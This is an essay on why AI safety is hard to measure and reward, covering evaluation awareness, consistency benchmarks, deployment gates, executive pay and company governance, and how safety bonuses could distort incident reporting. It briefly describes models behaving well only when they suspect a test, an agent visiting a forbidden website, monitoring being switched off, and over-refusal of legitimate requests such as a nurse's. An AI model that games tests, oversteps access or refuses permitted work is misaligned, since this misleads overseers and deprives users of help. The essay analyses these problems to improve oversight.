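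Counting failures would come too late for the gravest risks. Many developers worry about losing control of an AI system, which might happen only once. Even a long clean record can be consistent with frequent failures at scale. If an AI agent completes a million tasks without a serious failure, the formula used for fatal crashes gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below three per million tasks. A company whose agents perform ten million tasks a day could still have nearly 30 serious failures daily.

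The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent and typical. Copies of one model share the same faults, and some users search for requests that make it fail. The next model, which may arrive within months, starts with no track record.

Language models, unlike the cars that engineers could tune for a known route, can sometimes behave differently because they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model performed well above chance, though not as well as people. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass any number of randomly drawn tests, as long as they looked like tests.

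An average can also hide important failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and small variations of a question, the average fell to 86%. A team promised a bonus for passing 95% would have earned it on the first measure but not on the second. For an agent that handles payments or medical records, the second measure is closer to what its owner needs to know.

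Some remedies for driving milestones therefore carry over to advanced AI better than others. Counting every attempt would fix much of what went wrong on LMArena. Outside examiners are at least as useful for AI as they are for cars, provided they can see the training data and methods as well as the finished model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should also briefly train a model themselves, to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden.

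Gates transfer well to AI projects because they do not require anyone to estimate a rare risk. OpenAI introduced one for Astra by requiring an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Such an evaluation tests whether a model pursues what its developers intend. A similar gate could forbid switching off monitoring to finish a training run on time.

The random route test is the hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything that people will ask of them in the way an examiner can list the trips a taxi service will offer in one city. Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and they can monitor the model's behaviour after release. Deferred pay suits monitoring after release, but it does little against a failure so serious that withholding a bonus would no longer matter.

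### Pay tied to security and safety

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large AI company that ties executive pay to something like safety, in its case cybersecurity. In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's systems, and a government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress toward security milestones. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress the next month that security would decide one third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus.

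Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, which came to $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, according to the company's 2024 proxy statement. The cut was about 7% of his total pay of $79.1 million, most of which was stock. As at General Motors, much less of an executive's pay depended on the hard problem than on the value of the company. The security assessment is still useful because it requires directors to ask about security every year and shows staff that their superiors will have to answer for it.

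Anthropic has relied on rules about who controls the company. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes how a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The trustees therefore have less to gain from an early launch than shareholders do, and are better placed to judge whether a model is ready. However, the company can amend the trust's powers, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

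The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens the link between the share price and their own wealth but does not remove it, and someone giving away a fortune may still want it to be larger.

Employees who own stock in an AI company have an incentive like that of Google's car engineers, because a new model can raise the value of their shares long before anyone knows how safe it is. A safety bonus would have to compete with that incentive.

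### What a safety bonus could distort

A bonus for having few incidents would reward a company for not finding them. Suppose a company's AI agents cause 40 incidents in a quarter and its monitors catch half, so it reports 20. It then halves the true number to 20 and improves its monitors until they catch 90%, so it reports 18. A rival also starts with 40 incidents and 20 reports, but it makes its agents no safer and lets its monitoring decline until it catches only 25%. The rival reports 10 incidents and gets the bonus, even though its agents caused twice as many.

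In this example, a manager can lower the count of reported incidents without lying, by postponing an upgrade to the monitors or classifying an agent's visit to a forbidden website as a configuration error. Companies that are still deciding what counts as an incident have more freedom to do this than Cruise had after its car dragged a pedestrian. Employees may also stop reporting doubtful cases if a report costs their colleagues money.

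A bonus for refusing dangerous requests can reward too much caution, whereas Uber's engineers could improve their smoothness score by making the car brake less. An AI team could improve its score by making the model refuse more requests, and it would then refuse some legitimate ones, such as those from a nurse asking about an overdose or a programmer repairing a security flaw. If customers then moved to a less careful competitor, the refusals might not make the world safer.

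Paying people for finding problems would be better. An examiner could secretly plant 20 harmless faults in a company's training environments and internal systems each quarter, and part of the safety team's bonus could depend on how many the team found and reported. The examiner would know the true number, so the team could not raise its score by looking less carefully. Reporting a real incident would not reduce anyone's pay, but hiding one would forfeit the whole bonus.

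Under such a scheme, staff may learn what planted faults look like and search for those, just as a model may learn to recognise a test. The examiner would therefore have to base new faults on incidents that surprised everybody.
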